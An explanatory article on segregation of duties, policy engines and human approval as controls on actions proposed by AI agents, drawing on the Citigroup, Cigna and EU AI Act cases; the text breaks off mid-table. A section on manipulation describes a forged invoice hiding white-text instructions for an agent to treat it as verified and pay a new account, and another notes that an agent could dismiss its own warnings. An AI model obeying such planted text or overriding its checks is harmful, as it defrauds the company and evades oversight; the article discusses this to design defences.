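# Segregation of duties and policy engines as controls on actions recommended by AI

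## What segregation of duties and policy engines are

Segregation of duties, which many also call separation of duties, is the practice of dividing a task so that no single party can both start and complete it. Accountants, banks and software departments use it to guard against fraud and mistakes. A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a requested action and its circumstances, then returns a decision, usually to allow or refuse the action. Both are much older than today's AI systems, but they have a new use now that companies run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending payments or running commands. A company may want a person or another system to approve an agent's recommended action before it happens.

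### Three roles in one payment

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle its suppliers' bills. When a paper supplier emails an invoice for $18,400, the agent finds the matching purchase order and recommends that the company pay. The agent is the proposer, the party that recommends an action. A finance clerk, the approver, checks the recommendation against the company's own records and allows or refuses it. A policy engine could do this job instead of the clerk or alongside her. If the payment is allowed, the payment service, which holds the credentials for the company's bank account, sends the money. It is the executor, the party that carries out the action.

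The separation is real only if the agent lacks the powers of the other two. Suppose the agent holds the bank credentials and is merely instructed to wait for a message of approval from the clerk. A diagram of this process would still show the clerk between the agent and the bank. But a fault in the agent is now enough to move money, because only the agent's own behaviour makes it wait.

Powers outside the payment itself are also easy to overlook. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015), a paper on access control, gives the example of a finance system in which one person can both add new suppliers and approve payments to them. That person can register as a supplier and then approve their own invoices. The same problem arises if the manufacturer's agent can edit the bank details in the supplier file. The clerk believes she is approving $18,400 for the paper supplier, but the money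 goes to whatever account number the agent last entered.

### From cheques to computer systems

The familiar bookkeeping version of segregation of duties is the rule that a cheque needs two signatures. Accountants also try to have different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, record the transaction and reconcile the records afterwards. Banks call their version maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. One employee (the maker) enters a transaction, and a different employee (the checker) must confirm it before it goes through. Banking software now enforces this. Oracle's *Role Based Access Controls*, a documentation page for a bank payments product, describes "dual control", under which a second user with the right permissions must authorise every operation.

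Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, explain that segregation of duties discourages fraud because people have to conspire to commit it, which makes it more likely to be discovered. Someone who both creates and approves purchase orders can invent an order and pocket the money, but can't do so alone if someone else has to approve it. They trace the idea's place in computer security to R. Needham's 1973 observation that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

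In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the bookkeepers' practice into a rule for computer systems. They compared commercial and military security policies and argued that businesses need above all to keep their records correct, whereas military systems concentrate on keeping information secret. In their model, no user edits a protected record, such as a ledger balance, directly. Users can only run certified programs, which take the records from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a program and the records that the program may change on the user's behalf. The model separates duties by requiring the list to spread the steps of a process over different people, and by barring whoever certifies a program from running it.

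Professional societies and US government bodies responded quickly to the Clark-Wilson model, holding a workshop on it that October, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Simon and Zurko point out a practical weakness in the model. A security administrator had to work out the division of duties by hand, and because this was hard, administrators rarely repeated it, so the list of duties could easily be out of date.

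The principle has since become a standard item in security catalogues. The best known in the United States is NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that need separation, and to define access permissions in its systems that support that separation. A company that writes a policy but leaves everyone's permissions unchanged has met only the first requirement. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so an organisation should consider all of them together. The manufacturer would therefore review the supplier file and the payment service together. NIST also says that staff who administer access permissions should not administer audits.

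AC-5 refers to "individuals or roles". The next control in the catalogue, AC-6 on least privilege (giving each party only the access that its task requires), also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an AI agent. An organisation that treats AC-5 as a rule about staff could therefore document its employees' duties but not those of its AI agents.

### Static and dynamic separation

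There are two ways to keep a proposer from approving its own payment. Under static separation, a party that can propose payments can never approve any. Under dynamic separation, a party may hold both roles but may not approve a payment it proposed. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) explains that an administrator can enforce static separation by checking roles when assigning them, while dynamic separation requires the system to check both the role and the individual's identity at the moment of approval, because permission depends on who proposed the payment.

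Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought static separation might be so rigid that the security would cost a business more than the losses it prevents. Simon and Zurko call it neither practical nor realistic, since people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. In a finance office of three, for example, somebody has to cover for whoever is on holiday. This objection is much weaker for an AI agent. The agent does not need to cover for the clerk, and giving it an account that can only propose payments costs the company very little, so static separation looks like the sensible default for agents.

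The term "dynamic separation" can also mislead because it has more than one meaning. In the access-control standard of the American National Standards Institute, dynamic separation stops a user from having two conflicting roles active at the same time. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues object that conflicts also arise in business processes that run over several sessions. A clerk could propose a payment on Monday, log out, then log in as an approver on Tuesday and approve it. An agent that starts a new session for every task would avoid the check just as easily. The manufacturer needs a lasting record of who did what to which payment. Simon and Zurko describe this record as a three-dimensional table of parties, actions and objects, in which each cell shows whether that party has performed that action on that object.

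Even this record can be too narrow. If it covers only payments, a rule against acting twice on the same object would let an agent change the supplier's bank details and then approve the payment. Simon and Zurko's most flexible variant, history-based separation, bars a party from performing all the steps of a task on the same object "or collection of targets". The manufacturer could put the invoice, the supplier's file and the payment in one collection.

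They also insist that the separation must hold between users, not just accounts, since one person may have several accounts. The same applies to software. If the manufacturer gives one agent an account for proposing and another for approving, a system that compares account names will treat that agent as two different parties.

### How a policy engine handles a request

A policy engine applies rules like these automatically. The manufacturer's engine might work with three, again invented:

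- Permit a payment of up to $10,000 if the supplier is on the approved list and the invoice matches a purchase order.
- Permit a payment of up to $20,000 on the same conditions if a person has also approved it.
- Forbid any payment to a bank account whose details changed in the past 14 days.

The agent's recommendation to pay $18,400 then passes through five steps.

1. The agent sends a request that names the requester, the action, the supplier's account and the amount. NIST groups the facts that such a decision can rest on into attributes of the user, the action, the resource and the environment (the time of day, for instance).
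2. An enforcement point holds the request. This is the place in a system where an action waits until the policy engine has decided, and here it sits in front of the payment service.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the rules. The amount is too large for the first rule. The second would fit, but no person has approved the payment yet.
4. The engine returns its decision, a refusal, and the enforcement point carries it out. Once the clerk has approved, the agent can submit the request again and the second rule will permit it.
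5. The system writes the request, the decision and the rule behind it to a log, so that an auditor can later reconstruct what happened.

Suppose the supplier's bank details changed three days ago. Once the clerk approves the payment, the second rule permits it but the third forbids it. The engine needs a way to settle such conflicts, and the usual cautious choice is to let a prohibition override any permission. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* builds separation of duties on this principle, and mentions an alternative in which the engine works through an ordered list with the separation rules at the top. In an ordered list, a careless edit can disable a prohibition by putting a general permission above it. Organisations can write such rules in purpose-built languages such as Cedar, which Amazon uses at its gateway for agents.

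The third rule is a hard block if the system gives the user no way to override the refusal. If the software only showed an alert about the new bank details that the clerk could dismiss, the rule would be a soft warning. Some organisations need an option between the two. NIST's catalogue allows for an override in emergencies, such as a threat to human life, if the organisation defines in advance who may use it and when, and the system records each use.

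These controls work only if three conditions hold. First, every route to the money must pass through the enforcement point. If the agent's web browser has a saved login for the bank's website, the agent can pay without going through the policy engine. Second, the agent must be unable to edit the rules. Third, the engine must get its facts from somewhere other than the agent. This condition is the least obvious and probably the easiest to get wrong. For example, a rule that requires the invoice to match a purchase order gives little protection if the engine relies on a field that the agent filled in. The engine should look up the purchase order itself.

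Rules also leave gaps, because nobody can foresee every action that an agent might request. Under default deny, the engine refuses any action that no policy explicitly permits. If the manufacturer's agent asks to send a supplier an advance payment with no invoice, the engine refuses because none of the three rules covers advances. Computer scientists have recommended this default since the 1960s, mainly because people notice mistakes sooner. A forgotten permission under default deny blocks a legitimate payment and somebody complains within the day, whereas a forgotten prohibition under default allow lets a bad payment through, and it may be months before anyone notices. Default deny also leads to a higher false denial rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that an approver refuses.

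### How much harm the separation prevents

An approver lowers the chance that a bad action runs. By how much depends on the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the approver lets through:

harmful actions executed = bad recommendations × miss rate

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payment recommendations and 20 are bad. Without an approver, the company makes all 20 bad payments. An approver who misses 10% of them lets 2 through, and one who misses 80% lets 16 through. (These rates are invented, though researchers have measured real ones for people who supervise coding agents.) A miss rate of 80% is less absurd than it may sound, because the approver sees 49 good recommendations for every bad one and would be right 98% of the time if she approved everything without looking. Approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate, is hardly surprising under these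 conditions.

The company might respond by adding a second approver. If the two make errors independently, the second is no more likely to miss the bad payments that the first missed than any others. Their miss rates then multiply, so two approvers who each miss 10% of bad payments together miss 1%. If they have the same blind spot, the second approver catches nothing that the first missed.

| Approvers | Share of bad payments missed | Bad payments made, out of 20 |
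|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| One, missing 10% | 10% | 2 |
| One, missing 80% | 80% | 16 |
| Two, each missing 10%, independent errors | 1% | 0.2 |
| Two, each missing 10%, same blind spot | 10% | 2 |
| Two, each missing 80%, independent errors | 64% | 12.8 |
| Two, each missing 80%, same blind spot | 80% | 16 |

The figure of 0.2 means one bad payment in every 5,000 recommendations. Most real pairs of approvers will fall somewhere between missing errors independently and missing all the same ones. The number of bad payments that get through depends on the share of the first approver's misses that the second also misses. If the second catches half of them, one bad payment gets through in every 1,000 recommendations, five times as many as the company would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

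Independence takes effort to arrange. NIST strictly defines it for one narrow case, the filters that inspect files as they pass between networks. Two filters are independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. In NIST's example, two filters for JPEG images use different vendors' JPEG libraries, so that a bug in one library cannot defeat both. By analogy, two clerks who both read the agent's summary of the invoice are less independent than they look, and so are two copies of the same AI model. The clerks would do better if one read the summary and the other read the original purchase order.

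A second approver also refuses some payments that the first would have allowed. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 legitimate payments, one approver alone blocks 49, and two whose errors are independent block about 96. The company still has to pay those suppliers, so somebody has to sort out the refusals.

Separation also limits harm in a way that does not depend on anyone's attention. The agent lacks the executor's permissions, so the executor's limits cap the harm a bad recommendation can do. Suppose each of the 20 bad recommendations is for $200,000. If the payment service has no limit and a careful approver misses 10% of them, the company loses $400,000. If the service cannot send more than $20,000 at a time, it blocks all the $200,000 payments, even with a careless approver who misses 80%. Had all 20 been small enough to pass, the 16 that the careless approver missed would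 have cost at most $320,000. A crude limit can therefore make up for a lot of inattention, but the company would also want to limit the daily total, since an agent could otherwise request the same $200,000 in ten parts.

The cap no longer applies if the agent runs with the executor's permissions, or with those of a senior employee who has many. NIST's catalogue includes a control against software that runs with higher privileges than the person using it, because that person may indirectly gain the extra privileges. For example, a junior clerk who can instruct a payment agent with unrestricted permissions effectively has those permissions too.

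### Why manipulation differs from error

The arithmetic so far covers only accidental bad recommendations, but an attacker can also produce them on purpose. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a document, web page or message that makes an AI system follow an outsider's instructions. A forged invoice might contain white text, invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to treat the invoice as verified and use a new account number.

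If the agent could pay by itself, this one line would be enough. With a separate approver, the attacker has to mislead two parties, and what works on an AI model may not work on a clerk, who cannot see the white text and may remember the supplier's usual bank. A policy engine that reads only fixed fields, such as the amount and the account number, is even harder to mislead. It does not interpret the invoice's prose, so it can be wrong only about the facts in those fields.

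An attacker can also keep trying. If one approver misses 10% of bad payments, an attacker who makes 20 separate attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. With two independent approvers who each miss 10%, the chance falls to 18%. These figures assume that nobody reacts to the refusals. If the company blocks the sender after refusing the first invoice, the attacker gets only one attempt, which is a good reason to have someone read the log.

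The argument about conspiracy applies only partly to AI agents. Separation deters a dishonest employee because recruiting an accomplice is risky, and the accomplice might report the plan. An AI agent has no job to lose and no fear of arrest, so separation has to work by catching the bad payment. An attacker can mislead both the agent and the approver, without any conspiracy between them, if both read the same poisoned material. If the second approver is another AI model that reads the same invoice, the white text may mislead it too, and multiplying the two miss rates no longer gives the chance that both miss the fraud. Similarly, a clerk who checks the new account number by calling the telephone number on the forged invoice will reach the forger.

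## Two errors at Citigroup: three human approvers and an automatic limit

Approvers can all miss the same error even when nobody has forged anything to deceive them. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, the main banking arm of Citigroup, meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them close to $900 million, which was the interest plus the principal of a loan that Revlon did not have to repay until 2023. Three people had approved the payment. Less than two years later, a trader at a Citigroup company in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, and automatic limits stopped only part of it. Neither error involved an AI agent, but both are useful examples because a court and two regulators investigated them closely and published what people saw when they clicked.

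### How three people approved the Revlon payment

Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank sued them. Judge Jesse Furman of the US district court in Manhattan decided the case in February 2021 and reconstructed how the payment was made in his written opinion.

Citibank administered the loan, so it collected money from Revlon and passed it on to the lenders. That August some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Citibank had to pay them the interest they had earned so far. Flexcube, the Oracle software Citibank used to run the loan, had no straightforward way to pay interest to only some lenders. Staff instead entered the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would send every lender its interest, and staff would divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank.

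This is the opposite of default deny. Flexcube would pay out the principal unless staff diverted it, so Citibank's money was safe only if they entered the diversion correctly.

To do that, they had to put the wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields. Citibank's manual for the software gave this instruction. But the maker, the checker and the final approver all believed that PRINCIPAL alone was enough, which is what the field's name suggests.

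Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" review because it added a third person to the usual maker and checker. The maker, who worked in India for the outsourcing company Wipro, entered the wash account under PRINCIPAL and left FRONT and FUND as they were. The checker, also at Wipro, found the wash account where he expected it and approved the entry. The maker then emailed a senior Citibank manager in Delaware for final approval, noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager approved and repeated that the principal was going there.

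Flexcube displayed one more warning before it released the money. The warning was that funds would leave the bank, and it included a prompt to continue but no amount. The lenders were due interest, so the warning would have been just as true of the correct payment and gave nobody a reason to stop. Citibank discovered the error the next day.

The payment went through every required step and had three approvers at two companies on two continents, which would probably have satisfied an auditor. But all three saw the same evidence and misunderstood it in the same way. Closer attention would not have helped much, because a checker with that misunderstanding would still have seen the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field and approved the payment.

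The approvers needed to check something that did not depend on their mistaken belief about the three fields, such as how much money was about to leave the bank. Anyone who expected $7.8 million and saw nearly $900 million would have stopped.

A policy engine could have caught the error by comparing the outgoing payment with the money Revlon had supplied, since the principal came out of Citibank's own funds. A rule that checked the payment against Revlon's debt would have allowed it, because the amounts matched to the cent. Furman gave weight to this match when he ruled that the lenders had no reason to suspect a mistake and could keep the money.

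Lenders returned about $385 million and a group of hedge funds kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals vacated Furman's judgment, but by then the dispute had lasted two years.

A third person sometimes catches what two others miss. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025) reported in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that two employees missed the error before a third noticed it. But it seems wasteful to use human attention on an error like this. No customer has $81 trillion, so an automatic limit could have rejected the entry without blocking any legitimate one.

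### An order 7,600 times too large

Citigroup's London trading company, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, already had automatic limits in place on 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain. That morning, one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader planned to sell them as a basket, a single order covering many companies' shares.

The desk's order system, PTE, let traders enter the size of a basket either in dollars, under "Notional", or in units of a share index, under "Quantity". The trader typed 58 million under Quantity. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator.

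The trader checked the size before continuing. PTE had a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the outside data feed that supplied the price was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute", although several other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total. As in the Revlon case, the person checking had looked at the field that matched what they already believed.

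### 711 warnings in one box

PTE then opened a box with 711 warnings in a single list, 65 from hard blocks and 646 soft. This count comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The box had room for 18 lines, so reading the whole list would have meant going through 40 screens.

The hard blocks worked as the company had designed them. They cancelled any order for a single company's shares that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. This removed 58 orders, worth a total of $248 billion, out of 349.

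For the other 291 orders, the box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without scrolling through the list, and that one click dismissed every soft warning in it.

One of those warnings concerned the basket's total value, or "wave notional". PTE had a soft limit of $100 million on this value, and the basket was 4,440 times that size. But the warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Missing price data had therefore undermined both the field that the trader checked and the warning that should have corrected it.

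PTE also applied the hard blocks too narrowly. It dropped only the 58 orders that breached a hard limit and processed the rest, though so many breaches in a basket that should have totalled $58 million were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. The remaining orders would probably have made a poor hedge, since the blocked ones must have included orders for many of the largest companies in the index. Similarly, when an AI agent submits a batch of payments and several break a hard limit, it would be safer for the company to hold the whole batch than to block only those payments.

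The poor design of the pop-up explains only part of the failure. The FCA criticises the design and argues that good pop-ups make traders pause and reconsider. But after dismissing the warnings, the trader also clicked "OK" on a short final confirmation in PTE, which showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion.

Habit may explain this click better than the layout does. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may have learned from the display to override warnings. An earlier incident supports this. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in November 2020 another trader on the desk closed a warning about price limits that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often received this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Dismissing warnings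 quickly is reasonable when most are false alarms, but it makes traders more likely to dismiss a real one.

### What stopped the sale

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, which rejected a few and began selling the rest. The FCA traced what happened at each stage.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248bn |
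| The trader dismisses the soft warnings and sends the rest | 291 | $196bn |
| CitiSmart rejects orders because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart starts selling, then suspends some orders | 242 | $163bn |
| Sales completed before the trader cancels | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The sales that reached the market were less than 1% of what the trader had sent, but still about 24 times the intended order. They were limited largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread them over the rest of the day, and the orders ran for only about 14 minutes. An algorithm that sold everything at once could have done far more damage. Even so, several European share indices dropped sharply, and one fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade.

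CitiSmart also produced 284 alerts, each about an order above $25 million, but the alerts did not block any orders. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. Clients were asking that desk why the market was falling, and it was busy calling around the company and reading newswires to find out.

A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. Neither of the two supposedly separate checks downstream of PTE reached the trader in time.

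The trader found the error first, by chance. At 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, the trader opened a separate system that measures the desk's market exposure. It showed a negative position of $800 million instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The negative position was growing quickly and was almost all in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10.

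The risk system's display revealed the error after several layers of alerts had failed to. It measured what the desk now owned and owed, whereas PTE had recorded what the trader instructed. In this respect, one person with two sources of evidence did better than Citibank's three approvers with one. This suggests that a company adding a second approver should decide what that person will look at before deciding who it should be.

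### The limit that New York had

PTE had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its $2 billion limit applied to each company's shares separately, so a basket of 349 companies could in theory reach $698 billion without exceeding it. Hard limits on single items do little to contain an error that spreads across hundreds of items.

Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the error. The company never extended the block to the version of PTE that its European desk used. The London basket was 111 times the limit, so the block would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached CitiSmart.

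A second hard block would also have stopped the order had it covered the route the trader used. PTE compared the size of each order with the average number of that company's shares traded in a day. It refused orders above 95% of that average if they went straight to an exchange or outside broker, but gave the trader only a soft warning, set at 30%, if they went through CitiSmart's algorithms, as these did. According to the FCA, the 95% block would have cancelled every order in the basket had it applied to both routes. Checking every route is therefore not enough if the rules are weaker on some of them.

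Citigroup added both missing blocks to the European desk on 13 May 2022, only eleven days after the error. It had already cut the limit on each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The larger fine covers weaknesses in Citigroup's trading controls from April 2018 onwards.

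### Who may dismiss a warning

In segregation-of-duties terms, the trader both proposed the order and approved the part of it that only soft warnings covered. Hundreds of limits and a confirmation box made it look as if something else had reviewed the $196 billion. The hard blocks did separate proposer from approver, because the trader could not override them. A soft warning is a reminder that may well help a careful person who has made a slip, but it does not stop a careless or dishonest one. The FCA notes that a hard block on the basket would also have reduced the risk of deliberate abuse, though it stresses that this error was an accident.

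An AI agent that can attach an override to its own request can dismiss a warning, as the trader could. It may decide that the warning does not apply to its task, or it may follow an attacker's instructions, planted in the material it reads, to dismiss the warning.

A soft warning can become part of a real separation of duties if someone other than the trader reviews the dismissals. Citigroup did not do this. In August 2020, 21 months before the error, its internal auditors reported that managers of its European share trading did not monitor how traders overrode soft limits in PTE and another system. The auditors warned that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market, which is what happened. Reviewing dismissals afterwards would not have stopped this order, since the whole episode lasted about 15 minutes, but it might have revealed that traders were dismissing nearly every warning.

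Hard blocks also have weaknesses, one of which is that users may be able to change the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the company made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. The traders needed a risk committee's approval for such changes, but did not know this and never obtained it. If the proposer can raise a limit and then resubmit the same request, they can override a hard block as they would a soft one, with one extra step.

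A hard block can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, staff asked for the removal of some checks in a different Citigroup system because an earlier stage already performed them. Because of a software bug, removing them also switched off the block on duplicate orders. This had no visible effect until May, when the system sent an exchange more than a million orders for a single company's shares, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's monitors had been waiting for notifications from the block, which could not send any while it was off. The only way to confirm that a block still works is to send it a request it should refuse.

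Even a hard block that nobody can change or switch off stops only errors above its limit, and the limit has to leave room for legitimate business. Citigroup's new limit of $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a similar slip had made the order 50 times too large, it would have totaled $2.9 billion, below the limit, and the trader would again have seen a soft warning about the total. A limit of $100 million would catch that error, but it would also block every larger order that a client really wants.

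For this middle range, it is sensible to require a second person to release the order. The Revlon payment shows that this person needs more information than the proposer's screen provides. An approver who sees only that screen, with −58,000,000 in the value field, will probably sign the order too. The approver would do better with a total calculated from another source of prices, and with the size of the client's trade that the order is supposed to hedge.

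## Laws that require a separate human decision: health insurance and biometric identification

Citigroup could choose its own approvers and limits, but in a few fields the law makes part of that choice by forbidding an organisation to act on a machine's recommendation until people have decided. California has such a law for health insurers refusing claims, and the European Union has one for systems that recognise faces at a distance. This section starts with the practice ProPublica reported at the insurer Cigna, because a doctor had signed every refusal there.

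### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. She denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to internal records that ProPublica described in 2023 after an investigation with The Capitol Forum.

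Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis, called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average. One minute per claim would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

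In segregation-of-duties terms, the software was the proposer and the doctor was the approver. Unlike many approvers, she had the authority to refuse, but she had no information on which to base a refusal. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. The three approvers of the Revlon payment, by contrast, looked at the relevant screen. An approver who looks at nothing lets through about 100% of unjustified denials. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them no incentive to slow down.

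Cigna wanted PxDx because it made denials cheap. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that cheap claims used to cost more to review than to pay. A proper denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid the claims instead. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it added the test.

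PxDx used default deny, passing a claim it checked only if the list permitted that procedure for that diagnosis. Default deny is cautious for a bank because a refusal keeps the money where it is, but a refusal harms a patient who has already had the test. The usual argument that people quickly notice a wrongful refusal is also weaker here, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, but the reviewer who caught the error did not work for Cigna and had read the record.

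### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) reported that Cigna also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

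That filing belongs to a lawsuit that patients brought in a federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that their insurance claims never went through it and they had no evidence to the contrary.

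Drozd allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to continue. The plaintiffs' health plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx kept this promise. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Drozd rejecting a reading of the plan that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations at this stage, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way.

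The two sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a wider class of patients. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

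### What SB 1120 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (SB 1120, 2024) prohibits insurers from using an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. California already reserved these decisions for such clinicians. SB 1120 adds the explicit ban on software and a requirement that the clinician review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

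The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can probably still let software approve a claim by itself. The text is not quite clear, since it also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. Letting software approve claims would be sensible, because it saves clinicians' time for the decisions that can hurt a patient.

SB 1120 also requires the software to use the individual patient's clinical information and prohibits it from relying solely on data about groups. Insurers must review the software's performance periodically and let regulators inspect it.

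California splits enforcement between two regulators. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees health plans, checks their compliance during periodic on-site surveys and can impose a penalty for each failure. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime. The Department of Insurance oversees the other health insurers. A health plan that refuses a request must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

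### What the law would have changed at Cigna

SB 1120 would cover PxDx despite Cigna's main defences, because the law applies to any software tool, whether or not it is an algorithm, and to reviews done after the patient has been treated. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not considered each patient's circumstances, as the law requires, so the practice that ProPublica described would be illegal for a California health plan. The law would not have helped a patient in Maryland.

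It is less clear whether the practice was legal before SB 1120, which removes much of the doubt. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. But Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, pointed out that the state already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and he doubted that a review lasting seconds could comply.

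SB 1120 does less to help detect cursory reviews. A denial letter looks the same whether the doctor spent one second or ten minutes on the case, and the Cigna figures became public only because reporters saw an internal spreadsheet. The law keeps California's review deadlines of five business days for ordinary requests, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for care already received, but no rule sets a minimum time for a review. An insurer could display each file for six seconds and argue that the doctor had considered it. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), restates the clinician's role but sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

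If California enforced the law strictly, it would probably mainly change which claims insurers deny. Former executives estimate that a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, and Cigna expected to save only about $135 on each nerve test it refused. At those prices, an insurer that had to review each claim properly would save money by paying it instead.

### Two people for one face match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, requires at least two approvers for remote biometric identification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* reproduces the Act's description of such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. If a railway station's cameras report that a passenger matches a photograph on a watchlist, for example, nobody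 may act on the match under Article 14(5) until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not cover every camera used to identify people. The European Commission gives the example of a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans. This camera falls outside the definition because fans have to step in front of it. A false match could therefore keep someone out of the stadium, and the rule does not require two people to check the match first.

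Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are also exempt from the two-person rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches do more harm in these settings than in most others, since they can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The rule has no track record yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the start date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

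The two laws specify different things about the approver:

| | SB 1120 | Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|
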